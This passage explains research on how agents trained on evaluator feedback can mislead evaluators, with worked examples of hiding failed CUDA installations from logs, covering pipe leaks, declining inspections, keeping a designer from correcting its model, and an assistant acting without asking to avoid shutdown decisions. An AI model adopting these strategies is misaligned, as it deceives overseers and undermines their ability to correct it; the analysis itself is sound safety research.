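$$E^+(x) = \max\!\left(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(x)-G(x)\right), \qquad E^-(x) = \max\!\left(0,\,G(x)-G_{\text{obs}}(x)\right).$$

Write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for their averages under a policy. The paper then defines two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

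- **Deceptive inflation:** $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
- **Overjustification:** $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates them with household chores in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who would rather play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which makes the parents overestimate how clean the house is. A child can also carry the broom through the living room on the way to every other room, so the parents see the work in progress. This gives them a more accurate idea of how hard the child is working, but the cleaning takes longer and the child keeps walking past the television.

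Neither definition refers to what the agent intends, and Emmons explains that this was deliberate. If an agent learns by trial and error to behave in a way that misleads the evaluator and raises the agent's score, the definition counts this as deceptive even if the agent has no idea what the evaluator believes.

The choice of reference policy matters more. An agent that stands still leaves people ignorant of the name on page 79 of the phone book, but hardly anyone would call that deception. The paper avoids such cases by counting only errors about the return and using the truly best policy as the reference. So an agent doesn't have to teach the evaluator everything it could, but it may still count as deceptive if the best policy is unusually informative.

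The main result, Theorem 4.5, applies when observations are deterministic. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is optimal under $J$ but not under $J_{\text{obs}}$, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be optimal under $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not under $J$. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof uses the identity $J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, where $\bar E^+$ is the average overestimate and $\bar E^-$ is the average underestimate. Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, so the overestimate rises, the underestimate falls, or both. A higher overestimate together with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimate together with a lower $J$ is overjustification.

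The reference can't be just any policy, because if the trained policy had a higher true return than the reference, the gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ wouldn't have to grow. Determinism matters only for showing that training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. The rest of the argument works for any two policies that $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ rank in opposite orders.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how common or how large they will be, and its labels can be broader than their names suggest. In the pipe example, with a dry photo read as 0.8, the repair has an average overestimate of 0 and an average underestimate of 0.18. The cover-up has an average overestimate of 0.64 and an average underestimate of 0.04, so it shows deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because its underestimate and true return are both lower than the repair's, although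 covering a leak isn't justification in the ordinary sense. The underestimate falls because the agent produces fewer successes for the evaluator to underrate.

### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's software examples, an agent runs commands on a user's computer and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. A successful installation adds 10 to the reward, and a failed one subtracts 5.

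The agent can also discard error messages by adding a short instruction to the command. The log then still records a success but not a failure. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so they carry an extra penalty of $r$. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have stopped after installing the drivers, or it may have hidden a failure. Let $p_H$ be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure after reading such a log.

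The table gives the results when the installation succeeds half the time and $r$ is 1, the value Lang and colleagues use in some of their tests.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Score if $p_H = 0.5$ | Score if $p_H = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

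The best policy installs CUDA and reports any failure. Training produces this policy when $p_H$ is 0.9. When $p_H$ is 0.5, training instead produces a policy that hides failures, and the evaluator overestimates the return by 1.5 on average, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

The threshold comes from comparing the two logs that a failure can produce. A visible failure is worth −4 in total, while the evaluator values a log that doesn't mention CUDA at $1 - p_H(5+r)$. Hiding the error pays if the silent log looks better, which is the case when

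$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r$ at 1, the threshold is about 0.83. It doesn't depend on the success rate, because the two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. A larger penalty lowers the threshold, so if $r$ is 5, the evaluator needs to suspect a hidden failure only half the time. But no penalty is large enough if the evaluator never suspects hidden failures, because the evaluator then never applies it.

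A suspicious evaluator causes a different problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. If the success rate is only 10%, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. An evaluator with $p_H$ at 0.9 scores stopping at −4.4, because the log looks as though the agent has hidden a failure. Installing CUDA and logging the error scores −2.5, which is also its true value, and hiding the error scores about −2.9. Training therefore produces overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation it expects to fail, just to show that it hasn't attempted one in secret.

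A more trusting evaluator doesn't help, because the agent then attempts the installation and hides any error. No value of $p_H$ makes stopping the best choice under $J_{\text{obs}}$. If the agent hides errors, a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one leaves a better log, so any chance of success makes attempting score higher than stopping.

### Verbose logs for a sceptical evaluator

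In the other example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default command logs only errors, so it records nothing when an installation succeeds. A verbose command produces a long log of a success, which the evaluator would rather not read. The evaluator can't tell an unlogged success from no attempt, and $p_D$ is the probability they give to an unlogged success.

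Counting from the point where Python is installed, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success is worth $5-r$, and a failure costs 1. With a success rate $p$ of one half and $r$ at 1, the results are:

| What the agent does after installing Python | True value | Score if $p_D = 0.1$ | Score if $p_D = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
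| Installs NumPy with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The default installation is best. The agent instead produces verbose logs when the evaluator is sceptical, giving up half a point of true return on average to prove that it did the work. If the evaluator is trusting, the agent doesn't install NumPy, since it can stop and let the evaluator assume that the installation went well.

The switch happens where stopping and the verbose installation score the same. Stopping scores $5p_D$, and the verbose installation scores $p(5-r)-(1-p)$. They are equal at

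$$p_D = \frac{p(6-r)-1}{5},$$

which is 0.3 here. Below this level of trust the agent logs verbosely, and above it the agent stops. No value of $p_D$ leads to the default installation as long as it sometimes fails. Stopping always produces the quiet log, while the default installation produces it only after a success and otherwise reports an error.

Lang and colleagues also ran the training procedure on both examples with a simulated evaluator. They fitted a reward model to the evaluator's choice probabilities for every pair of distinct runs, then computed the best policy for that reward. They held the success rate at one half and varied the penalty and the evaluator's beliefs. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour always switched where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, the agent logged verbosely in four settings where the theory predicted it would stop. The simulation checks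 the mathematics, but only studies with human raters can show how real evaluators read such logs.

Emmons and Filan discuss whether overjustification resembles costly signalling, an idea from economics in which people prove they have some quality by giving something up. Emmons points out that here the human is the one who loses something, while the agent's score goes up. Filan suggests that the extra information may help someone who worries about what agents do and is designing the next one. The definition doesn't count that benefit unless the true return includes it. A customer who will use the agent again might reasonably prefer a few verbose logs at the start.

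### Whether a less rational evaluator would do better

The analysis assumes an evaluator who forms probabilities over entire runs, computes expected returns and uses these to choose by the Boltzmann rule. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't do this and, in complex environments, form beliefs about at most a few relevant features. They call Boltzmann rationality optimistic because they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. They support this with their three-action example, in which no pattern of choices by the evaluator leads training to the best action.

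That example shows that a different way of choosing can't always solve the problem, but the CUDA example suggests that evaluators who reason badly don't always get worse agents. When CUDA installs half the time, an evaluator with $p_H$ at 0.9 gets an agent that reports every failure. The evaluator's suspicion is useful even though it is wrong about this agent. The agent never leaves a log that omits CUDA, so the logs never directly contradict the suspicion.

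This complicates the argument that an evaluator's belief improves as the evaluator learns. Suppose the evaluator notices that the agent has always reported its failures and reasonably lowers $p_H$ to 0.5. Another round of training would then produce an agent that hides failures. To keep the honest agent, the evaluator must keep reading silent logs as if the agent might be dishonest.

An overestimate also doesn't prove that training selected the wrong policy. Lang and colleagues give an example with four actions in which the evaluator overestimates the best one. In a simplified version with pipes, suppose a soldered joint is worth 1 and a clamped joint 0.6. They look the same in the photo, so the evaluator values either at 0.8. On an old pipe, soldering fails nine times in ten and leaves visible damage worth 0. On average, soldering is then worth 0.1 and scores 0.08, while clamping is worth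 0.6 and scores 0.8. Training selects clamping, which is the best policy even though the evaluator overestimates it by 0.2.

The agent shows no deceptive inflation here, because its policy is the reference policy and the overestimate hasn't increased. Evaluators can also underestimate. In another of the paper's cases, the best action looks the same as a disastrous one, so the evaluator gives both a low score and training leads to mediocre behavior that the evaluator also undervalues. Evaluators can find out how far off their estimates were by inspecting the finished work, but they also need to know what the alternatives would have achieved to judge whether the agent should have acted differently.

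## Whom the agent gains by informing or misleading

An agent can often decide how much it and others learn about its work. It can leave the cover off the joint, send the customer a second photo or test the pipe for its own information. Whether it gains by doing so depends on whose belief sets the reward and how the reward changes with that belief.

### The curvature rule

Let $b(s)$ be a party's current belief about the hidden state $s$, and suppose the agent can arrange for the party to see some evidence $e$. If the agent shares the party's prior and likelihood, and the party knows the agent's policy, then both give each possible piece of evidence the same probability $P(e)$. The agent's expectation of the party's posterior is

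$$\sum_e P(e)\,b(s \mid e) = \sum_e P(e \mid s)\,b(s) = b(s).$$

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because, in any given state, the probabilities of all possible evidence add up to 1. The agent can spread out the party's belief, but it can't expect to change its average.

Now let the reward be a function $\rho$ of that belief. If $\rho$ is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards, Jensen's inequality gives

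$$\mathbb{E}\left[\rho(b_e)\right] \ge \rho\left(\mathbb{E}[b_e]\right) = \rho(b),$$

where $b_e$ is the belief after seeing $e$. The agent then never expects to lose by informing the party, and usually expects to gain. If $\rho$ is concave, the inequality reverses and the agent does best by withholding evidence. If $\rho$ is linear, the two sides are equal, so evidence affects the reward only if somebody acts on it.

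The rule fails when the agent and the party disagree about how likely the evidence is. If the agent's probabilities are $P(e)$ and the party's are $P_b(e)$, the agent expects the party's belief to change by

$$\sum_e \left[P(e) - P_b(e)\right] b(s \mid e).$$

The agent can then gain even under a linear reward, by producing favourable evidence more often than the party expects. Suppose an evaluator assumes that agents repair 77% of pipes. It expects a dry photo 92% of the time and gives the pipe a 0.74 chance of being fixed before it sees the photo. An agent that covers every leak always produces a dry photo, so it always raises that belief to 0.8.

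### Declining a free inspection

Suppose an agent has just done a proper repair and believes with probability 0.9 that the pipe is fixed. Somebody offers a free inspection that always reveals the truth. The agent expects its belief to rise to 1 with probability 0.9 and to fall to 0 with probability 0.1. Its expected reward depends on which function of its own belief the designer chose:

| Reward | Without the inspection | With the inspection |
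|---|---|---|
| 1 if the belief in "fixed" is at least 0.9, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The larger of the two probabilities | 0.9 | 1 |
| The belief in "fixed" itself | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the threshold reward, the agent declines the inspection. This may be harmless when nobody can do anything about a failure, so suppose instead that the agent can redo a failed repair, with the same chance of success, and that doing so subtracts another 0.3 from its reward. Under the linear reward, the inspection now gains the agent 0.06 on average, because it finds a failure one time in ten and redoing the repair then adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

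The agent with the threshold reward still declines the inspection. Redoing a failed job would bring its belief back to 0.9 and its reward back to 1, but the second repair would subtract 0.3 in one job out of ten, lowering its average reward from 1 to 0.97. By declining, it leaves 10 pipes in 100 leaking instead of 1. The agent rewarded for the larger probability accepts the inspection but has no reason to redo a failed job, because it is already certain that the pipe leaks and a second repair would make it less certain.

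A threshold reward is neither convex nor concave in the agent's belief, so an agent may want some evidence but not too much. Suppose the agent's belief is 0.8 and the threshold is still 0.9. The agent earns nothing without a test and 0.8 on average with a perfect one, but it can earn more with a less accurate test. Of 90 such pipes, 72 are fixed and 18 leak. If a test passes all the fixed pipes and 8 of the leaking ones, a pass raises the agent's belief to 72/80, or 0.9, and the agent collects its reward on 80 of the 90 pipes, an average of about 0.89. It therefore prefers this test to a perfect one, even though the test misses almost half the leaks.

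Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) show that the same approach works when gathering evidence carries a penalty, provided the penalty is proportional to the expected fall in uncertainty. If the penalty is $k$ per nat and $H$ is the entropy of the belief, the agent's choice depends on the curvature of $\rho(b) + kH(b)$. Entropy is concave, so when $\rho$ is linear the sum is concave for any $k > 0$, and the agent turns down every inspection whose result it can't use.

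### Persuading an evaluator who knows the policy

Economists call this problem Bayesian persuasion, in which a "sender" chooses what evidence a "receiver" will see. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Before seeing any evidence, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the full result.

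Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60.

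The judge makes no mistake in reasoning. She knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it, and her belief that the defendant is guilty still averages 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without the investigation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a general method for finding the sender's best average payoff. They plot the sender's payoff as a function of the receiver's belief, then draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. The curve's height at the prior is the best average payoff. For the prosecutor, the curve rises in a straight line from a payoff of 0 at a belief of 0 to a payoff of 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

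The leaking-pipe example works the same way if the evaluator gives a verdict instead of an estimate. Suppose the evaluator knows the agent's policy, signs off a job if the probability that the pipe is fixed is at least 0.8, and gives a reward of 1 for each job signed off. The agent's score is this reward minus its own costs. If it repairs every pipe, its average score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If it keeps to the earlier mixture of 100 repairs and 30 cover-ups, the probability that a pipe is fixed given a dry photo just reaches 0.8. The evaluator then signs off all 120 jobs with dry photos, and the agent's average score rises to 0.67, although the true average return is only 0.48.

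If the evaluator had rewarded the probability itself, the same mixture would have scored 0.48, and the agent would have done better to repair every pipe. So knowing the policy protects only a linear objective. Many evaluations end in a yes or no, so they lack this protection.

A stricter evaluator narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the evaluator requires a probability of 0.95, the agent still gains by covering about 6 leaks in 100. Robertson finds something similar in a model of a judge who gives more weight to a wrongful conviction than to a just verdict. The prosecutor gains even if the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, provided he doesn't underestimate her aversion. In the pipe example, an agent that aimed for 0.8 when the evaluator required 0.95 would get no jobs signed off.

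Kamenica and Gentzkow's result relies on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor can't hide a finding once he has it. They show that a sender without commitment can gain no more than one who has it. For a trained agent, the nearest equivalent of commitment is a policy that stays fixed while the evaluator learns it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor knows the judge's prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops that assumption and, for problems with two possible states, works out the best signals and the priors that are worst for the sender.

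### When the agent and the evaluator start from different priors

The judge and the prosecutor start out agreeing that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without such agreement, a sender can gain even if its payoff is linear in the receiver's belief. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects, and the politician's payoff equals that effort. The two have different priors about the benefit, and each knows the other's.

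| Benefit of the project | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The bureaucrat expects the project to have a benefit of 1.7. The politician expects only 1.1, so she thinks a full test would reduce his effort. She can instead run a pilot that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his estimate falls to 1.5. If it isn't, his estimate rises to about 1.83. He thinks the probability that the pilot rules out 1.5 is 0.6, so he expects his estimate to stay at 1.7 on average. She thinks that probability is 0.9, so she expects his estimate to average 1.8.

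The pilot's result is accurate, and the bureaucrat interprets it correctly given his own prior. But the politician thinks that if the benefit isn't 1.5, it is almost certainly 1. She has chosen a test whose result she expects to mislead him.

To see how this fits the curvature rule, let $p_A$ and $p_E$ be the priors of an agent and an evaluator, and let $v(s)$ be the value of state $s$. The agent's expected payoff can be written as an average over the evaluator's own probabilities, with this value at each posterior $q$ that the evaluator might reach:

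$$V(q) = \left[\sum_s \frac{p_A(s)}{p_E(s)}\,q(s)\right]\left[\sum_s v(s)\,q(s)\right].$$

The second bracket is the evaluator's estimate, and the first corrects for their disagreement about how often the evaluator will reach that posterior. Each bracket is linear in $q$, but their product usually isn't.

With only two states, such as "fixed" and "leaking", the product is convex if the agent is more optimistic than the evaluator and concave if it is less optimistic. Suppose the agent gives "fixed" a probability of 0.9 and the evaluator gives it 0.5. The agent expects a perfect inspection to raise the evaluator's probability to 0.9, so it invites one. If the agent's probability is 0.2 and the evaluator's is 0.8, the agent expects an inspection to lower the evaluator's to 0.2, so it doesn't invite one. With three or more states and a payoff that rises smoothly with the evaluator's estimate,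 Alonso and Câmara prove that some test benefits the agent for almost every pair of priors, even when the evaluator is already more optimistic than the agent.

They point out that private information can have the same effect if the receiver doesn't realise that the sender has it. An agent that has covered a leak and quietly avoids an inspection is in this position. The evaluator can again defend against this by knowing the agent's policy. If the agent accepts inspections only after real repairs, an evaluator who knows this can treat a refusal as proof of a cover-up.

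### Histories that the designer's model misreads

When the reward comes from the designer's model, the agent has nobody to persuade or make suspicious during a run. The reward depends on how the model interprets each history, so a frank admission in the log can change it only if the designer gave the model a way to use the admission.

Suppose the designer's model has the right success rates but assumes that a camera sees a covered leak half the time, with each photo an independent chance. In fact, the cover always hides it. The model gives a covered pipe a 0.2 chance of being fixed. After five dry photos, that chance becomes

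$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^5} \approx 0.89.$$

If photos are free, the agent can cover the leak, take five photos and score 0.79, well above the 0.6 for a repair. The designer's model predicts that five dry photos in a row will follow a cover-up only 22.5% of the time and that the average belief will stay at 0.2, but in reality they follow every time. An agent that plans with the designer's model expects no gain from this strategy. An agent that has a better model or learns by trial and error can discover the gain, much as a trial-and-error learner can with faking a sensor.

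If the designer later revises the model using the agent's logs, the agent can gain by influencing what the designer learns. A corrected model would leave the agent with 0.6 per job instead of 0.79. An agent that plans beyond the revision would therefore give up as much as 0.19 on each later job to keep the designer from finding the error, for instance by never photographing a joint with the cover off. If the error instead worked against the agent, for example because the model assumed that only half of repairs hold, an agent that does good repairs would gain by returning to document them.

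An agent that plans as if the current model were permanent has no reason to inform or mislead whoever revises it, though it will misjudge how much reward its later work will receive. Designers can also train a new agent after each revision, so that the agent whose logs shaped the new model never receives reward under it. This works only if the old agent doesn't care how much reward its successor receives.

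### Treating ratings as evidence

These objectives all reward the agent for a belief. An agent can instead try to maximise the true-state objective and treat people's ratings as evidence about what they want. It still has to estimate the state with its own posterior, so it can still be wrong about the world, but it doesn't value a higher rating for its own sake.

Michael Cohen has proposed an agent of this kind. A human evaluator sees the agent's actions, observations and past rewards, and enters a new reward at each step. The agent assumes that the evaluator has a utility function and a prior, and that the evaluator updates this prior on what they have seen and enters the expected utility of the current state. The agent infers the utility function from the rewards and chooses the policy that gives the highest utility in the states it expects to reach, whatever rewards the evaluator would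 enter there.

Suppose the agent can move to any state numbered from 0 to 10. Each state is worth either its number or minus its number to the evaluator, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. If the agent ignores the rewards, its expected utility is 0 whatever it does. It does better by moving to 5 and using the reward there to learn what the evaluator likes. If the reward is positive, it then moves to 10, and if not, to 0. Its total utility is 15 in the first case and −5 in the second, which averages 5.

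Suppose a state worth −1 looks just like one worth 10, and the agent could lead the evaluator to give the better state a probability of 0.8. The evaluator would then enter a reward of 7.8 at every step. An agent maximising reward would mislead the evaluator, but Cohen's agent would not, because it counts the state as worth −1. Misleading the evaluator would also make later rewards harder to interpret.

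This depends on the agent having a good model of how the evaluator forms ratings. If the customer approves of a photo showing a dry surface and the agent wrongly thinks the customer knows about the leak underneath, it will conclude that the customer doesn't mind leaks.

Another objection to the proposal is that the evaluator may now be the one with an incentive to deceive. The agent does what is best under its own prior, so an evaluator with a different prior could get a better result by entering whatever rewards lead the agent to the evaluator's preferred policy, instead of reporting utilities honestly.

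In the pipe example, the customer can gain by exaggerating how much a fixed pipe is worth. The agent wrongly thinks covers stop 85% of leaks, while the customer knows the true rate. If the customer truthfully reports a value of 1, the agent covers the leak. If the customer claims a value of $v$, the agent compares $0.85v - 0.1$ for covering with $0.9v - 0.3$ for repairing, and switches to the repair once $v$ is above 4. A claim above 4 therefore raises the customer's true return from 0.1 to 0.6.

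But suppose the agent can also replace the section of pipe, which works 95% of the time and costs 0.5. The agent expects $0.95v - 0.5$ from a replacement, which is the highest of the three expected values whenever $v$ is above 4. The customer ends up with 0.45. No claimed value will make the agent prefer the repair, but showing it a few failed covers would.

Cohen accepted the objection but didn't consider it a big problem, because he thought human evaluators would be wise to report honestly instead of assuming they know something the agent doesn't. That is good advice when the evaluator probably knows less than the agent, but it is less convincing when the evaluator knows more. In that case, the agent needs some way to receive evidence about the world as well as ratings.

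### A helpful assistant that hides something

In an assistance game, the person and the assistant share a reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The assistant should normally benefit from keeping the person well informed, because both gain when the person chooses better.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a variant of the CUDA example in which the optimal assistant reveals its errors. The assistant installs CUDA, which works half the time, on a machine with logging switched off. The person can then run an experiment, which gives 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. If the assistant first switches logging back on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average.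 Lang and colleagues' training procedure, by contrast, could favour an agent that hid its errors.

An agent can sometimes help a person by interfering with what they observe. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give the person strictly more information. In one of their examples, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. The best it can do is remove the incompatible ones, so that the person can pick any version that remains.

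The person learns less about what is available but more about what to install. If they know the assistant's policy, they can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, based on what the person can infer from them. They prove that, by this definition, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference. An optimal pair without interfering actions also always exists if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the person unlimited messages without penalty.

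These theorems show only that some optimal pair exists, and the person's part in it may be demanding. Suppose the assistant needs to learn whether a person prefers computers built for graphics processors or for ordinary processors, but both available machines are of the ordinary kind. The assistant could mislabel one as the graphics kind and watch which the person picks. An honest alternative is for the person to signal the preference by choosing machine 1 or machine 2, but this requires an agreed code and may mean taking the machine they like less. If the person just picks the machine that looks best, the assistant's best response is to interfere. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if the two can communicate in both directions.

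Withholding information can also help a person who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7. A full manual lists the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better option. If the person follows the Boltzmann model with a rationality parameter of 1, they get 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The average is lower with the manual because when it shows that the better option is worth only 1, the person chooses that option just 73% of the time.

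Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off with five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers. The person saw one number for each product. The assistant saw the other number for some products and could hide products from the person. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products and so making the choice itself.

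The assistant in these examples shares the person's reward, so hiding something helps the person. But to an observer, its behaviour may look the same as that of an agent hiding information against the person's interests. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an assistant has withheld information and letting them override it.

### When the agent doesn't ask

An assistant can also keep a person out of a decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) studies an assistant that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person choose between those two options. The assistant and the person get the same payoff. In the original version of the game, the person observes everything relevant, and a rational person can always be trusted with the decision. In this version, each may know something the other doesn't.

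In their File Deletion Game, the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code gives 0, and running it gives:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The optimal assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, which raises the average payoff to 1.75. It bypasses the person in half the cases, even though the person is rational and wants the same thing as the assistant.

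If the assistant's observations add nothing to what the person already knows, it can always wait without losing anything. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the full number, the two can coordinate better, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but to do so the assistant runs one type of code without asking.

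Limited communication can have the same effect. If the person ignores what the assistant's decision to wait implies, the payoff can be worse when they are better informed, so the assistant may gain by keeping them less informed.

The optimal policies maximise the shared payoff by construction, but Garber and colleagues argue that avoiding a shutdown for the sake of that payoff may still be worrying, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything the person cares about. They leave open how often examples like theirs occur in practice.

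### Incentives under each objective

The table covers what the agent gains through beliefs. An agent may have other reasons to inform someone, such as getting help with a failed repair.

| Objective | Whom the agent gains by informing | Whom it gains by misleading or keeping uninformed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's belief, linear | Itself, if it can act on the result | Nobody | The agent plans with the model that sets its reward |
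| Agent's belief, with a threshold | Itself, while its belief is below the threshold | Itself, once its belief has reached the threshold | Same as above |
| Evaluator's belief, linear, policy known | Nobody directly | Nobody | Shared prior and likelihood, and the evaluator follows every change of policy |
| Evaluator's belief, with a threshold, policy known | The evaluator, just enough to reach the threshold | The evaluator, about which approved jobs are bad | The agent can choose how revealing its evidence is |
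| Evaluator's belief, fixed reading of the evidence | The evaluator, if they underrate its work | The evaluator, if bad work can look good | The evaluator's policy assumption is wrong |
| Evaluator's belief, different priors | The evaluator, if the agent is more optimistic | The evaluator, through selective tests | With only two states, selective tests don't help a less optimistic agent |
| Designer's fixed model | Nobody | Nobody, but misread histories can score higher | The model's prior or likelihood is wrong |
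| Designer's model, revised later | The designer, about errors that lower its score | The designer, about errors that raise its score | The agent plans beyond the revision |
| True state, with ratings as evidence | The evaluator, if this makes ratings more useful | Nobody, but the evaluator may gain by misleading the agent | The agent models the ratings correctly, and the evaluator's incentive comes from different priors |
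| Reward shared with a person | The person, in most cases | The person, by hiding observations or acting without asking | The agent has private information, or the person makes mistakes or doesn't communicate preferences |

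## Experiments with models rewarded on their own confidence or a judge's impression

Language models provide much of the experimental evidence on these incentives. Researchers have trained them to raise their own confidence, which comes close to rewarding the agent's belief, and to please a judge, which rewards the evaluator's belief. Most of these experiments use maths or programming problems with known answers. The answers are not used to calculate the reward, but researchers can use them to compare the reward with the true result throughout training.

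### What a model's confidence measures

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary $V$. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities $p_t$ are from the uniform distribution $U$, averaged over the $n$ tokens of the response $y$:

$$\text{SC}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v \in V}\log\left(|V|\,p_t(v)\right).$$

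It is 0 when the model finds all tokens equally likely, and it grows as the model rules tokens out.

Self-certainty is only loosely a measure of a model's belief about the answer. Suppose somebody asks a model whether a pipe is fixed, and its vocabulary has four tokens, two of which are "yes" and "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the other three tokens 0.1 each has a self-certainty of 0.43. A model that gives "yes" and "no" 0.49 each and the other two tokens 0.01 each has a self-certainty of 1.27, although it favors neither answer. Its score is higher because it gives so little probability to the other two tokens. Most tokens in a real response aren't part of the answer, so predictable wording can raise the average self-certainty whatever the answer is.

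In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times, and each response earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. If 10 of 16 responses end in 42, the model gives that answer with a probability of roughly 0.63, averaged over all the ways it might reason. This may differ from the probability that 42 is right. The model can also raise its average reward from 0.63 to 1 by always answering 42, without learning anything about the problem.

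### Learning maths without the answers

Confidence can still be a useful reward if a model tends to be more confident when it is right. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 maths problems with self-certainty as the only reward. The smaller models wrote seven responses to each problem, and the larger ones sixteen. The training method, GRPO, then compared these responses and made the more self-certain ones more likely. A penalty discouraged the models from drifting far from their starting point.

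For comparison, they also trained models with a reward for correct answers. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on MATH500, a maths benchmark. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
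| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 |

The self-certainty reward also made the 3B model better at programming, although the training included no programming problems. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, compared with 8.5% after training with the reward for correct answers.

The 1.5B model's jump probably came more from learning to respond properly than from getting better at maths. Before training, it often answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so any reward that favoured coherent text would have helped. This explains less of the gain in the larger models. The reward also had to carry some information, because the 3B model's performance fell sharply when Zhao and colleagues rewarded its responses at random.

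### What happens when training continues

Zhao and colleagues also tried optimising self-certainty directly. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Their GRPO version uses only the difference between each response's self-certainty and the group's average, scaled by the spread of the group, so a model gains nothing from becoming more certain of all its responses by the same amount. They concluded that this normalisation made training stable.

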